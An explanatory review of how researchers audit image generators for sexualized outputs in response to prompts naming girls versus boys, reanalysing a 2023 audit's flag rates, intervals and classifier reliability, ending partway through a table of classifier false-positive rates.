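# Sexualized outputs of text-to-image models for prompts naming girls: gender and age asymmetries

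## How image generators are tested with matched prompts

A text-to-image model produces a picture from a written description, called a prompt. Well-known examples are Stable Diffusion, which anyone can download, and DALL-E, which runs on OpenAI's own machines. Researchers audit these models for social bias, mostly by checking whom they depict as a nurse, a judge or a chief executive. A smaller line of work concerns children. Auditors write a plain, nonsexual prompt that names a girl and a matching one that names a boy, then count how often each returns a sexualized image, meaning one that presents a person in a sexual or sexually suggestive way, with or without nudity.

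The best-known comparison of this kind is *Contrastive Language-Vision AI Models Pretrained on Web-Scraped Multimodal Data Exhibit Sexual Objectification* (Wolfe, Yang and colleagues, 2022), presented at a conference in June 2023. A classifier marked up to 73% of one generator's pictures as sexualized when the prompt named a girl, and never more than 9% when it named a boy. Newer models have replaced the generators in the study.

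There is little research related to that audit. *Survey of Bias In Text-to-Image Generation* (Wan, Subramonian and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 36 papers, 32 of which dealt with gender. Of those 32, 23 looked at occupations, and the survey lists only two under sexual or explicit content. The method therefore comes largely from studies of occupations, and some of its conventions are less suited to studying sexualized outputs.

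### From prompt to picture

Given the prompt "a photo of a girl reading a book", an image generator first turns the words into a long list of numbers, called an encoding. Early versions of Stable Diffusion do this with the unmodified text half of CLIP, a model trained on some 400 million images and captions from the web to score how well a text and an image match. Training moves the encoding of each image closer to the encoding of its own caption and further from those of other captions. The numbers that stand for "girl" therefore reflect the kinds of pictures that appeared with that word online.

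Stable Diffusion is a diffusion model, trained by adding noise to images little by little and learning to reverse the process. To make a new picture, it starts from pure noise and removes some at each step, guided by the encoding of the prompt. A number called the random seed determines the starting noise, so the same prompt with a different seed gives a different girl, book and room. OpenAI (2025) instead built GPT-4o's image generator into the chat model itself, where it produces a picture piece by piece, much as a chat model produces text.

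Companies that run image generators for customers usually add checks around them. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card*, from September 2026, describes a language model that processes each request before the image model receives it and may refuse. A second model then checks the text and any uploaded picture before they reach the generator, and can block the request. It also checks the finished picture and can withhold it. Stable Diffusion has a simpler output filter, a separate component that checks generated images for "not safe for work" (NSFW) content and replaces any it flags with a black square. According to CompVis' *Model Card for stable-diffusion-safety-checker*, this filter is also derived from CLIP.

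Researchers have to state whether they audited a model or a hosted service. A model, in the narrow sense, is a file of learned numbers called weights. A researcher who downloads it can fix the version, settings and seed, and repeat the run next year. A hosted service is a model plus its checks, and the company can change any part of it without notice. In *Stable Bias*, Luccioni, Akiki and colleagues (2023) prefer the term "text-to-image systems" because many components shape the final image and it is hard to tell which of them causes a given bias. Wolfe and colleagues left DALL-E out of their experiment because they did not know what OpenAI had done to reduce bias in it.

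The difference can be large. When OpenAI ran prompts designed to break its rules on sexual content, one of the two Images 2.5 models produced a harmless picture for 10.4% of them, the moderation layers blocked 89.1%, and 0.52% led to a violating image that would have reached the user. These prompts were hostile, so the figures don't measure how the system handles plain ones. An outside auditor would have seen only these results, and would have had little way to know what the image model would have drawn without the checks.

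### Changing one word

Matched prompts are identical except for one word or phrase. The auditor changes that word or phrase, generates many images for each version from different seeds, labels every image, and compares the share of images with each label across versions. Luccioni and colleagues, for example, put "man", "woman", "non-binary person" or plain "person" into the same sentence about a portrait of someone at work. Wolfe and colleagues put "girl" or "boy" after a stated age and made 100 images per prompt, each from a different seed.

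Kolli, Emami and colleagues (2026), in *ContextBias*, show what a careful version looks like on newer models. Their subject is professions. They wrote 1,656 prompts from fixed templates for 92 occupations and ran them on FLUX.1, Stable Diffusion XL, Stable Diffusion 3.5 and Qwen-Image. They held every setting fixed except the seed, made ten images per prompt on each model, and ended up with 66,240 pictures. They also included paraphrases of their prompts, since a result that holds for one wording only is a result about that wording. (Wording is a real choice: Luccioni and colleagues tried several openings for their sentence and kept the one that gave the most realistic pictures.)

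A matched-prompt test of an image generator is a controlled comparison, but it holds only the rest of the prompt fixed. When one word changes, the clothing, pose, setting and apparent age in the pictures can all change too, and these are part of what the auditor wants to measure. Tests of models that read images can control more. *Measuring Social Bias in Vision-Language Models with Face-Only Counterfactuals from Real Photos* (2026) edited the faces in photographs to change apparent race and gender, and kept background, pose, clothing and approximate age the same. If a model then judged two versions of a photograph differently, the face was the likely reason. A matched-prompt test can show that replacing "boy" with "girl" changed the pictures, but it cannot by itself show which association with the word caused the change.

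Human annotators or a classifier then label the images. An NSFW classifier is a program that sorts images into sexual and non-sexual categories, usually by giving each category a score and flagging the image when a score passes some threshold. The moderation model described in OpenAI's *Omni-moderation-2024-09-26 Information for developers* (2026) returns both a score and a yes or no for each category. Moving a threshold changes how many images are flagged even if the images stay the same, and classifiers also make mistakes.

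Careful studies check the accuracy of their labels. Kolli and colleagues ran their labeling program on 2,200 images per model whose prompts stated the right answer, and it labeled between 86.4% and 92.1% correctly. They also gave 1,200 images to three human annotators, who agreed with one another about 91% of the time. Because a generated figure has no actual gender or age, even a good label records only what a viewer would perceive. As Wan and colleagues point out, "gender" in this literature means perceived gender presentation.

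### Flag rate, difference and ratio

The flag rate is the share of generated images that a classifier or filter marks as sexual. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an auditor makes 100 images for each of two matched prompts, and the classifier flags 12 for "girl" and 3 for "boy":

- flag rates: 12/100 = 12% and 3/100 = 3%
- difference: 12% − 3% = 9 percentage points
- ratio: 12% / 3% = 4

The asymmetry between the two prompts is the difference in their rates, or how many more images per hundred are flagged for "girl" than for "boy". The ratio is how many times as common flagged images are for "girl", and it is unstable when the counts are small. If the classifier had flagged one fewer image for "boy", the ratio would have jumped from 4 to 6, while the difference would have changed by only one point. If it had flagged none, the ratio would be undefined. Rates of 60% and 51% are also 9 points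 apart, but their ratio is only about 1.2, and they describe a very different generator. It is best to report both rates so that readers can calculate the ratio themselves.

Composite scores are worse in this respect. Kolli and colleagues use one that divides a label's percentage share by one plus the number of percentage points by which that share varies across contexts. For dancers labeled female, three of the models they tested score 100 and FLUX.1 scores 19.7. A gap this large can come from a small difference in output, since a model that drew 98.5% of its dancers as women, with a spread of four points between contexts, would also score 19.7.

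Chance also affects the measured difference. With 100 images per prompt, the 95% margin of error around the invented 9-point difference is about 7 points either way, so the true gap could plausibly be anywhere from 2 to 16 points. With ten images per prompt, a single image changes the rate by ten points, which is acceptable only if the auditor pools many prompts. Kolli and colleagues have 180 images per occupation and model after pooling.

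Auditors of hosted services must decide whether to calculate rates per request or per picture, a choice that rarely arises in the studies of professions. Suppose a service refuses 50 of 100 requests naming a girl and shows 50 pictures, of which a classifier flags 3. For boys, it refuses none of 100 requests, and the classifier flags 3 of the 100 pictures. The rate per picture is 6% for girls and 3% for boys, but the rate per request is 3% for both. Both calculations are valid, but an audit that leaves out the refusals omits half of the service's responses to requests naming girls. Output filters raise the same question, because auditors must decide whether a withheld picture counts as flagged. Wolfe and colleagues reported the images that Stable Diffusion's own filter had caught along with those that their classifier flagged.

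### Four notions that come apart

Much of the confusion about these numbers comes from four words that people use as if they were one.

Nudity is a matter of clothing, and an image can contain it without being sexual, as a medical diagram of the human body does. A picture of children at a swimming lesson is as innocent as one of a math class, but a classifier that relies heavily on bare skin may wrongly label the swimming picture as sexual.

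Sexualization is about how someone treats or presents a person. The American Psychological Association's *Report of the APA Task Force on the Sexualization of Girls* (2007) gives four conditions, any one of which is enough:

- a person's value comes only from sexual appeal or behavior
- being attractive, narrowly defined, counts as the same thing as being sexy
- others make the person into a thing for their sexual use
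- others impose sexuality on the person inappropriately

The task force considers the last of these especially relevant to children. In one of its examples, a coach or local journalist plays up the sex appeal of a soccer team of adolescent girls to attract fans. This sexualizes the girls even though they are dressed in their soccer kit.

Sexual objectification is narrower because it is only the third condition on that list. It means treating a person as a body or a collection of body parts and ignoring their feelings and intentions. Wolfe and colleagues took this concept from psychology and used it in their paper's title. Their flag rates measure something broader, since a suggestive picture can still show a whole person with a face and a mood.

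Child sexual abuse material (CSAM) is a legal category narrower than "sexualized image". Several treaty definitions depend partly on whether a depiction serves "primarily sexual purposes". ECPAT (2025), an international network against the sexual exploitation of children, gives the example of an anatomical photograph that falls outside the definition in a scientific textbook but may fall inside it on a pornographic website. A classifier cannot determine that purpose from the pixels alone. Some material that is not CSAM still counts as harmful. In an overview of its terminology guidelines, ECPAT (2025) lists "sexualised images of children" as a separate recommended term, and OpenAI's *Build with child safety in mind* names CSAM and the sexualization of children as separate harms. The OpenAI document also warns developers that a general moderation tool does not replace dedicated CSAM detection.

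An NSFW flag is therefore at best evidence of sexualization. Nudity alone can trigger it, and it does not establish whether an image is objectifying or illegal.

### From a flag rate to a claim about image generators

Wolfe and colleagues write that the default representation of girls under 18 is sexualized in image generators guided by CLIP. People usually take a broader claim from such audits, that image generators in general sexualize girls by default. Inferring the broader claim from a table of flag rates requires four premises.

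1. **The prompts differ only in gender.** On paper they do. But English speakers often call a grown woman a girl and less often call a grown man a boy, so the swap may change the suggested age along with the gender.
2. **The label means the same for both groups.** If a classifier flags a girl in a swimsuit and passes a boy in swimming trunks, some of the asymmetry belongs to the classifier. In the worst case all of it does.
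3. **The stated age fixes who appears in the picture.** A prompt can state an age of 15 and return someone whom every viewer takes for 25. The asymmetry would survive that, but as a finding about what the word "girl" brings up, and less clearly as one about pictures of children.
4. **The tested system resembles the systems in use.** A rate measured on downloadable weights from 2022 need not hold for a newer model, still less for a service that refuses some requests and withholds some results.

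The conclusion also has a weakness, because "by default" is ambiguous. It can mean that sexualized pictures appear without being requested, or that the generator normally returns them. Stable Diffusion's highest rate in the audit was 42%, which is high enough to support the first meaning but, at less than half, not the second.

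## The 2023 audit of prompts naming girls and boys

The rates of 73% and 9% come from the last of four experiments in the paper by Wolfe and colleagues. The first three tested CLIP itself and a captioning program built on it. The fourth tested whether the associations the researchers had found in CLIP carry over to generated images. If they do, a generator guided by CLIP might return sexualized images for prompts with nothing sexual in them.

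### Two generators and fourteen prompts

The team ran VQGAN-CLIP and Stable Diffusion 1.4, which use CLIP in different ways. Stable Diffusion uses CLIP only to encode the prompt, and its own training on captioned images then shapes what it draws. VQGAN-CLIP, an open tool that digital artists took up in 2021, combines two models that other groups had trained separately. VQGAN turns a grid of numbers into a picture, and CLIP scores how well the picture matches the prompt. The program then adjusts the numbers to raise the score and repeats the process many times.

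The VQGAN in this experiment was trained on ImageNet, a collection of photographs sorted by category, without captions. Any association VQGAN-CLIP makes with the word "girl" therefore comes from CLIP. This makes VQGAN-CLIP a more direct test of CLIP than Stable Diffusion, which better represents what the public was using at the time.

Each prompt gave an age in years and the word "girl" or "boy", and did not mention clothing, place, activity or style. The ages ran from 12 to 18, which makes fourteen prompts. Each of the two generators produced 100 pictures per prompt, for a total of 2,800.

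Wolfe and colleagues started the age range at 12 because an earlier psychology study had found self-objectification, the habit of viewing one's own body as an observer would, in girls with an average age of 11.64. Based on a review of research on self-objectification, they expected the share of sexualized pictures to grow over the teenage years. The age range makes sense for a paper about objectification, but 18 is the only adult age in it, so the experiment can't show how the rates for teenagers compare with those for a woman of 30.

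A classifier then put every picture into one of five categories, three of which the researchers counted as sexualized. These three range from merely suggestive to explicit, and the published rates combine them. A combined rate of 73% could reflect many different mixes of suggestive and explicit pictures, so it is not enough to support the claim in the paper's discussion that the two generators produce "pornography by default" for a teenage girl.

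For ethical reasons, nobody on the team looked at the pictures for ages 12 to 17. They looked only at those for age 18, which two of them labeled by eye to check the classifier.

### The rates

The paper's text gives only a few of its 28 rates. The table lists the rates with 95% intervals, which are not in the paper and were calculated from the counts alone.

| Generator | Prompt | Flagged, of 100 | 95% interval |
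|---|---|---|---|
| VQGAN-CLIP | girl, 17 | 73 | 64 to 81% |
| VQGAN-CLIP | girl, 18 | 47 | 38 to 57% |
| VQGAN-CLIP | boy, 18 | 3 | 1 to 8% |
| Stable Diffusion | girl, 14 and 18 (highest) | 42 at each age | 33 to 52% |
| Both | boy, highest at any age | 9 | 5 to 16% |

On both generators the classifier flagged far more pictures for girls than for boys. The pattern across ages is less consistent.

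Wolfe and colleagues report that VQGAN-CLIP's rate for girls rose over the teenage years, as they had expected, but then fell from 73% at 17 to 47% at 18. With 100 pictures at each age, the 95% interval for that drop is about 13 to 39 points, so chance is unlikely to explain it. They suggest that CLIP may associate the ages 16 and 17 especially with sexual content. The classifier may also have missed more pictures at 18 than at 17, since it flagged fewer of the pictures for 18 than either human reviewer did. But no one reviewed the pictures for 17, so it could have missed just as many there.

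Stable Diffusion's results showed no relation to age. This counts against the idea that the rise with age reflects a pattern CLIP picked up from society, because CLIP guides both generators. The idea could still be right, because the two generators used different versions of CLIP and Stable Diffusion had also learned from captioned images of its own. But the age trend appeared in only one generator and did not hold at the last of the seven ages, so it deserves much less confidence than the gap between girls and boys.

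### The misquoted 73%

In the paper, the rate of sexualized outputs for prompts naming girls peaks at 73% for VQGAN-CLIP, at age 17, and at 42% for Stable Diffusion, at ages 14 and 18. The abstract on the preprint's listing page combines these results as "up to 73% of the time for VQGAN-CLIP and Stable Diffusion", which could be read to mean that Stable Diffusion also reached about 73%.

The shortened sentence is defensible if "up to" refers to the higher of the two generators' maximums, but it overstates the highest rate for Stable Diffusion, the more widely used generator, by 31 percentage points.

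Later papers can lose the distinction in other ways. *Stable Diffusion Exposed* (Wu, Nakashima and Garcia, 2023) cites the experiment as showing that models are more likely to produce sexualized images for prompts naming a girl of a given age. This is accurate but omits the generators and the rates. A short summary could include both: "In 2022 a classifier flagged up to 42% of Stable Diffusion's pictures and up to 73% of VQGAN-CLIP's for prompts naming a teenage girl, and at most 9% for boys."

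### Pictures that Stable Diffusion withheld

Stable Diffusion's 42% is harder to interpret because the model's own output filter replaces images it blocks with black squares, which contain nothing for the researchers' classifier to flag. The paper's text states that results from the filter and the classifier "are provided", but it gives no rule for combining them and no separate count for either.

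The rule matters more than it might seem. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the filter blacks out 20 of 100 pictures and the classifier flags 22 of the remaining 80. Three rates are then possible:

- 42%, if the auditor counts the black squares as sexualized
- 22%, if the auditor counts them as clean
- 27.5%, if the auditor drops them and divides 22 by 80

Counting the withheld pictures as sexualized seems the most sensible choice for an audit of the model, since the model did draw them. But the rate for Stable Diffusion then depends on both the filter and the researchers' classifier, while the rate for VQGAN-CLIP depends only on the classifier, so the difference between 73% and 42% is not a clean measure of how much worse VQGAN-CLIP was. If the filter withheld pictures of girls more readily than pictures of boys, it would also widen the measured asymmetry for Stable Diffusion, even if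 the classifier treated both groups alike.

### Could the gap be chance?

According to the caption of the results chart, both generators produced sexualized images "significantly more often" for girls. In a scientific paper, "significantly" normally refers to a statistical test. The paper reports effect sizes and significance tests for its work on CLIP, but none for this experiment.

The counts are simple enough for a reader to fill the gap. The intervals in the table use Wilson's method, which suits small counts better than the usual "plus or minus". For the 3 flagged pictures of boys at 18, the usual method would give a range that starts below zero. With p as the observed share, n as the number of pictures and z = 1.96 for 95% confidence, Wilson's interval is:

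(p + z²/2n ± z × √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

For 42 flagged pictures out of 100, the interval is (0.439 ± 0.099) / 1.038, or about 33 to 52%. For 9 out of 100, it is about 5 to 16%, far below the first interval.

A standard test of two proportions leads to the same conclusion. The difference between 42 and 9 is 5.4 times its standard error, and chance alone would produce a gap that large less than once in a million tries. The comparison is also conservative, because it sets Stable Diffusion's rate for girls against the highest rate that either generator reached for boys at any age.

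The caption's "significantly" is very probably right, at least for the ages where the paper states the girls' rates in words, even though the paper does not show the calculations. The researchers made fourteen comparisons, seven ages on two generators, so some could appear significant by chance. The usual remedy is to require stronger evidence from each comparison. If the classifier flagged 9 boys, a single test would need at least 19 flagged girls to reach the 5% level, and a strict correction for fourteen tests raises the requirement to 25. All the rates for girls that the paper states in words are well above that.

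However, these calculations only estimate how much the results would vary if someone ran the same prompts again on the same generators with new random seeds. They leave out the uncertainty that comes from the wording. All fourteen prompts share one template, so the experiment gives little evidence about other wordings, and using a hundred seeds per prompt does not make up for that.

Wu and colleagues, by contrast, took captions that mention a person, swapped in "woman" or "man", and kept every other word. One of their sources, a large collection of captioned photographs called COCO, yielded 51,219 sets of matched prompts. They gave all the prompts in a set the same seed, so each comparison started from identical noise, whereas Wolfe and colleagues drew a different seed for every picture. Wu and colleagues tested Stable Diffusion 1.4, 2.0 and 2.1 this way, but they measured which objects appear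 and how similar the pictures are. Nobody seems to have used their prompts to count sexualized images.

### Why "up to" overstates the typical rate

Both headline rates are the highest among seven ages. The highest rate is a biased summary because it comes from whichever age happened to get the most flagged pictures.

The bias can be estimated for Stable Diffusion by supposing that its true rate for girls was 35% at every age. The count in a batch of 100 pictures would then have a standard deviation of about 4.8, and the highest of seven such batches would on average be 1.35 standard deviations above the true rate, or between 41 and 42%. The observed peak of 42% is therefore about what a constant rate of 35% would produce, and its position at ages 14 and 18 is not evidence that the rate differs at those ages.

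Similarly, the 9% peak for boys is consistent with a constant rate of about 6%. Correcting both peaks shrinks the gap between girls and boys from 33 percentage points to about 29. These figures are illustrative because the true rates may vary by age, but they suggest that reporting "up to" figures exaggerates Stable Diffusion's asymmetry only modestly.

VQGAN-CLIP's rate, by contrast, does seem to change with age, so 73% is the top of a range and a poor guide to the rates at other ages. The average over all seven ages would be 69% if every age from 12 to 16 had matched the rate at 17, and it must be lower because the rate reportedly rose with age.

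Comparing 73% with 9% has a second problem. The 73% is for one prompt on one generator, while the 9% is an upper limit for boys across all ages and both generators, so the two figures may not be for the same age and generator. The paper's text gives both rates only for VQGAN-CLIP at age 18, with 47% for "girl" and 3% for "boy". This difference of 44 percentage points (95% interval about 34 to 54) is the better number to cite because both prompts used the same age and generator, and because this is the only pair whose images anyone checked by eye.

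### "Girl" and "boy" are not symmetric words

The two prompts may differ in more than gender. People call grown women "girls" more readily than they call grown men "boys", and this habit probably also appears in the web captions used to train CLIP. How often it appears there would have to be measured, and the paper does not raise the question. The limitations it lists mostly concern the photographs used in its first two experiments, on emotion and captions. Those photographs show only white women.

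A hypothetical example shows how much the usage could matter. Suppose half the captions with "girl" describe adults, but only a tenth of those with "boy" do. Suppose also that 40% of the pictures of adults and 2% of the pictures of children are sexualized, regardless of gender. A generator that reproduced this mix would have a flag rate of 21% for "girl" and about 6% for "boy". The 15-point gap would come entirely from captions using "girl" for adults more often than "boy".

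The obvious reply is that the prompts stated an age, and "a 14-year-old" leaves no room for a woman of 25. This would settle the matter for a human reader. For a generator it depends on how much weight the number carries once CLIP has encoded the prompt, and the audit's own results point in two directions. On VQGAN-CLIP, moving from 17 to 18 changed the rate by 26 points, so the number clearly had an effect. On Stable Diffusion the rate had no relation to age, which is what one would expect if the word "girl" did most of the work. The objection is therefore more serious for Stable Diffusion. (A flat rate could also mean that the generator heeds the age and sexualizes girls of every age equally, which would be worse.)

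The use of "girl" for adult women could explain the asymmetry without excusing it. Someone who asks for a picture of a girl of a stated age and gets a sexualized one gets the same picture whatever the cause. But the objection does affect how to interpret the result. If the generators mainly associate "girl" with adult women, the experiment measured how they sexualize women, along with their failure to follow the stated age.

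A partial check would be fairly easy and would not require prompts about minors. Both "girl" and "woman" are natural words for an 18-year-old, so an auditor could run both at that age, along with "boy" and "man". If the gap between "woman" and "man" were about the same as the gap between "girl" and "boy", the difference in how "girl" and "boy" are used would explain little of the gap at that age. Wolfe and colleagues did not include the "woman" and "man" prompts.

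### Later tests

No published study appears to have repeated the experiment by prompting a newer generator with "girl" and "boy" at stated ages and counting the sexualized images. Part of the reason is that Wolfe and colleagues, citing ethical and legal concerns, decided not to release the code that generated the pictures. Another team would have to rebuild the experiment and face the same concerns. A handful of other studies each share some features with it.

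The closest study is *Aesthetics as Structural Harm* (Doh, Gulati and colleagues, January 2026). The researchers generated 13,200 pictures with each of Stable Diffusion 2.1 and Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium. Their prompts asked for a front photo of an Asian, Black or white woman or man, either with no further description or with one of ten adjectives such as "happy" or "untrustworthy", and each model made 200 pictures per prompt. They mainly studied the link between attractiveness and other traits, but they also ran the same NSFW classifier as Wolfe and colleagues and counted the same three categories as sexualized. The classifier flagged pictures of women more often than pictures of men for both models.

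This result helps with the objection about words, since "woman" and "man" cover the same ages. It shows an asymmetry between the genders with prompts that ask for a simple portrait and don't use the word "girl", on a model released in late 2024. It can't replace the missing comparison for girls, because the prompts name adults and state no age. Doh and colleagues present the rates as heatmaps split by race and adjective and give no overall figure for each gender in the text, so it is hard to judge whether the gap grew or shrank between versions. They caution that NSFW detectors may be quicker to flag women. Both studies used the same classifier, so such a bias would affect both, and their agreement can't rule it out.

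A Google study avoids some of these problems by using ordinary requests. In *Harm Amplification in Text-to-Image Models*, Hao, Srinivasan and colleagues (2024) used 497,157 prompts from people who were trying out generative models, and made four pictures for each with Stable Diffusion 2.1. They scored both the prompt and the picture for sexual content and looked for cases where the picture scored higher than the prompt warranted. This happened significantly more often in images of women than of men. The method accounts for what the user asked for, and the result does not depend on one template. But the prompts were not matched, so pictures of women and men may have come from different sorts of requests.

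Developers now often tune image generators with a reward model, a program that scores pictures for qualities such as beauty or how much people would like them. Stable Diffusion 1.4 was not trained this way. In *Bias at the End of the Score*, Abdel Magid, Guo and colleagues (2026) tested how optimizing for these scores changes pictures of people. They gave three generators plain prompts naming a "female" or "male" subject of a given race, then adjusted the starting noise to raise the finished picture's score. With the reward model that had the largest effect, the share of pictures that a classifier marked as NSFW rose by an average of 19 percentage points for female subjects and 7 for male subjects.

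The number is a change, not a rate, so it can't be compared with the 42% from 2022. The researchers also adjusted individual pictures rather than retraining a generator, so the finding applies only indirectly to commercial models. Even so, the gap between the genders widened as the pictures improved by these reward models' standards, which is evidence against the assumption that the asymmetry must fade as generators improve.

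One result in *Erasing 'Ugly' from the Internet* (2025), a study of beauty standards in generated images, points the other way. Human participants rated how unsuitable for work the pictures were. Pictures of women from neutral prompts tended to get lower ratings. Pictures of men from prompts with positive or negative descriptions, and of women from negative ones, scored significantly higher. The comparison mixes gender with the tone of the prompt, so it does not directly contradict the earlier audits. But its neutral prompts are the ones most like those of Wolfe and colleagues, and people rather than a classifier rated the pictures. If more studies with human raters found the same pattern, the case for an asymmetry between adult women and men would need rethinking.

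None of these four studies concerns children. *Adultification Bias in LLMs and Text-to-Image Models* (2025) does state girls' ages in its prompts, and it covers newer generators, including one from Meta. It examines adultification, the perception of Black girls as older and more sexually mature than white girls of the same age. It compares Black girls with white girls, so it can't show how either group compares with boys.

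The largest gap in the evidence concerns commercial generators. *Neutral Prompts, Non-Neutral People* (2026) audits two of them, Google's Gemini Flash 2.5 Image and OpenAI's GPT Image 1.5, using prompts that do not specify the person's gender. It measures the gender and skin tone of the people depicted, but not how many images are sexualized.

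## What an NSFW flag measures

Some of the asymmetry in the 2023 audit could come from its classifier instead of the generators. Wolfe and colleagues anticipated this objection and compared their classifier with human judgments. Other researchers have since measured how often such classifiers flag harmless pictures of women and men. Both kinds of evidence are incomplete, but together they give a rough idea of how large the classifier's effect could be.

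### Five categories and one flag

The classifier was an open program called NSFW Detector, which has five categories. Wolfe and colleagues counted three as sexualized: pornographic, "sexy" and pornographic artwork. The other two are neutral and other artwork. The program's maintainers define the categories by nudity and sexual content, without mentioning age. Its labels therefore don't distinguish a sexualized picture of an adult from one of a child. *ProGuard* (2025), a newer moderation system, has a separate category for sexualized contexts involving minors.

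The program's neural network gives each picture five scores that add up to one, and researchers have turned these scores into results in different ways. In an invented example, a picture scores 0.40 for neutral, 0.35 for "sexy", 0.15 for pornographic and 0.05 for each of the two artwork categories.

- Wolfe and colleagues used the category that the program assigns, which is normally the one with the highest score. This picture would count as neutral.
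- *Large image datasets* (2020), a critique of the photo collections used to train AI, added up the three sexual categories. The picture would get an NSFW score of 0.55.
- Leu, Nakashima and Garcia (2024), in *Auditing Image-based NSFW Classifiers for Content Filtering*, flagged a picture only if its pornographic score was above 0.7. This one would pass easily.

Two studies can therefore use nearly the same classifier and still report rates that aren't comparable.

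*Large image datasets* also found an early hint of a gender pattern. It ran a five-category classifier, built on the same small network design as the 2023 audit's, over the 1,000 classes of ImageNet. Young women predominated in the classes with the highest scores, and one swimwear class averaged 0.859 out of 1. This correlation may arise because web photographs of young women really are sexualized more often, or because the classifier gives high scores to young women whatever they are doing. Telling these apart requires identifying the sexualized pictures without relying on the classifier.

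### The check on 200 pictures

Wolfe and colleagues collected human labels for one age on one generator. Before the classifier ran, two researchers independently labeled the 200 VQGAN-CLIP pictures whose prompts stated an age of 18. Half of the pictures came from the prompt naming a girl and half from the one naming a boy. The differences and ratios below are calculated from the published rates.

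| Labeled by | Girls flagged, of 100 | Boys flagged, of 100 | Difference | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First researcher | 75 | 9 | 66 points | 8.3 |
| Second researcher | 88 | 12 | 76 points | 7.3 |
| Classifier | 47 | 3 | 44 points | 15.7 |

Both human raters found a larger absolute difference than the classifier did. This is the best evidence that the classifier didn't create the asymmetry, at least for these 200 pictures. But the ratio was smaller in the human ratings. Sexualized pictures were seven or eight times as common for girls according to the humans, and about 16 times as common according to the classifier.

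The paper summarizes agreement with Cronbach's alpha, a statistic psychologists developed to check whether a questionnaire's items measure the same thing. A value of 1 means perfect consistency, and many researchers treat 0.7 as acceptable. Alpha was 0.86 for all three raters, 0.79 for the first researcher with the classifier, and 0.73 for the second researcher with the classifier.

These values are less reassuring than they look, because alpha rises when the pictures differ a lot and the raters notice. Here the pictures came from two groups, girls and boys, which the raters flagged at very different rates. If each rater had flagged as many pictures from each group as the table shows, but had picked them at random within the group, alpha for the three raters would still have been about .68, even though they would have had no shared view about any individual picture of a girl.

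The published numbers do allow a better check, although the paper doesn't make it. For two raters who answer yes or no, the formula is:

alpha = 4c / (v₁ + v₂ + 2c)

Here v is p(1 − p) for a rater who flags a share p of the pictures, and c is the share that both raters flag minus p₁ × p₂. The classifier flagged 50 of the 200 pictures and the first researcher flagged 84. If both flagged 49 of the same pictures, c would be 0.245 − 0.105 = 0.14, and alpha would be 0.56 / 0.711 = .79, the published value. An overlap of 48 or 50 would change the second decimal. The same calculation for the second researcher gives an overlap of 50, which is every picture the classifier flagged.

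The first researcher disputed at most one of the classifier's flags, and the second disputed none. Nearly all of the classifier's errors in this set were images it failed to flag.

The classifier also seems to have missed a larger share of the sexualized pictures of boys. It flagged 47 of the 88 pictures of girls that the second researcher considered sexualized (53%), but 3 of the 12 pictures of boys (25%). The pattern is similar with the first researcher's labels. Nine or twelve pictures of boys are too few to establish a difference, but such a difference would explain why the classifier exaggerated the ratio.

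For pictures of girls alone, the same counts give an agreement (alpha) of at most .70 between the classifier and the first researcher, and about .48 between the classifier and the second. The classifier is therefore much better for comparing how many sexualized pictures each group has than for judging whether a particular picture of a girl is sexualized.

The human labels aren't an independent standard either, because the two researchers took their criteria from the classifier's categories and agreed on them beforehand. They also added some criteria, such as framing that leaves out the person's face, which comes from the psychology of objectification. The classifier's category descriptions don't mention this kind of framing, so some of the classifier's apparent misses may reflect the researchers' broader definition.

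The check's largest limitation is that it covered only age 18 and only VQGAN-CLIP. Wolfe and colleagues describe many of that model's pictures as cartoonish or distorted, which may have made them hard for a program trained on web images to recognize. Stable Diffusion's pictures are more realistic, which could lead to fewer misses or more false alarms. The check therefore supports the 47% and 3% figures directly, but the 42% figure only by analogy.

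### How biased would the classifier have to be?

Two error rates determine how far a flag rate can stray from the truth. Sensitivity is the share of sexualized pictures that the classifier flags. The false-positive rate is the share of all other pictures that it flags by mistake. Then:

observed rate = sensitivity × true rate + false-positive rate × (1 − true rate)

Errors in an NSFW flag can create a gender gap where none exists only if the error rates differ between girls and boys. If the rates are the same, errors shrink any true gap, because the observed difference equals the true difference multiplied by (sensitivity − false-positive rate). With a sensitivity of 80% and a false-positive rate of 5%, a true gap of 40 points would be measured as 30.

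An example shows how large that difference would have to be. Stable Diffusion's highest rate for girls was 42%, and the ceiling for boys was 9%. Suppose that 10% of the pictures in each group were truly sexualized and that the classifier caught 80% of them, which would add 8 points to each rate. For girls, the other 34 points would have to come from the 90% of pictures that were harmless, which would require a false-positive rate of about 38%. For boys, the other 1 point would require a false-positive rate of about 1%.

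The choice of 10% as the true rate hardly matters. If the true rates are equal and sensitivity is 80%, the boys' flag rate of 9% means that the true rate can't be above about 11%. For any true rate between 0 and 11%, the false-positive rate for girls is between 37 and 42%. If false positives explain the whole asymmetry, then the classifier flagged about two in five harmless pictures of girls and almost no harmless pictures of boys.

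The 200 labeled pictures are evidence against this, but weaker evidence than the near-absence of disputed flags suggests. The researchers considered so many of the girls' pictures sexualized that few harmless ones were left to test, 25 by the first researcher's labels and 12 by the second's. With at most one false alarm among the 25 and none among the 12, the 95% intervals for the false-positive rate extend to about 20% and 24%. Both limits are well below 37%, but a substantial bias is still possible.

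Misses could also create the gap. If 60% of the pictures were sexualized in both groups, and the classifier caught 70% of those showing girls but only 15% of those showing boys, it would report 42% and 9%. Its sensitivity would have to be 4.7 times as high for girls as for boys, but in the labeled set it was about twice as high. If the second researcher's figures applied to Stable Diffusion and there were no false alarms, the true rates would be about 79% for girls and at most 36% for boys. Correcting for the misses would shrink the ratio but widen the difference to at least 43 points.

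### Audits of NSFW classifiers

Leu and colleagues ran three classifiers on photographs of real people that contained nothing sexual, so that every flag was a false positive. About 11,000 photographs came from a large web collection called Google Conceptual Captions, and another 11,600 from COCO. Human annotators had already recorded the perceived gender of the people in them. The classifiers were:

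- a five-category network like the one in the 2023 audit, but with a different internal design
- a network trained on top of CLIP, which the organization behind Stable Diffusion's training data supplied for filtering that data
- the output filter of Stable Diffusion 1.5, which flags a picture if CLIP places it too close to any of 17 undisclosed concepts

*An Art-centric perspective on AI-based content moderation of nudity* (Riccio, Curto and colleagues, 2024) tested three other classifiers on 3,173 artworks tagged as male or female nudes. The study treated artistic nudity as safe, so every flag again counted as an error. The table lists the false-positive rates from both audits, with the artworks in the last three rows.

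| Classifier | Pictures | Women | Men | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five-category network | Web photos | 1.2% | 0.2% | 1.0 points |
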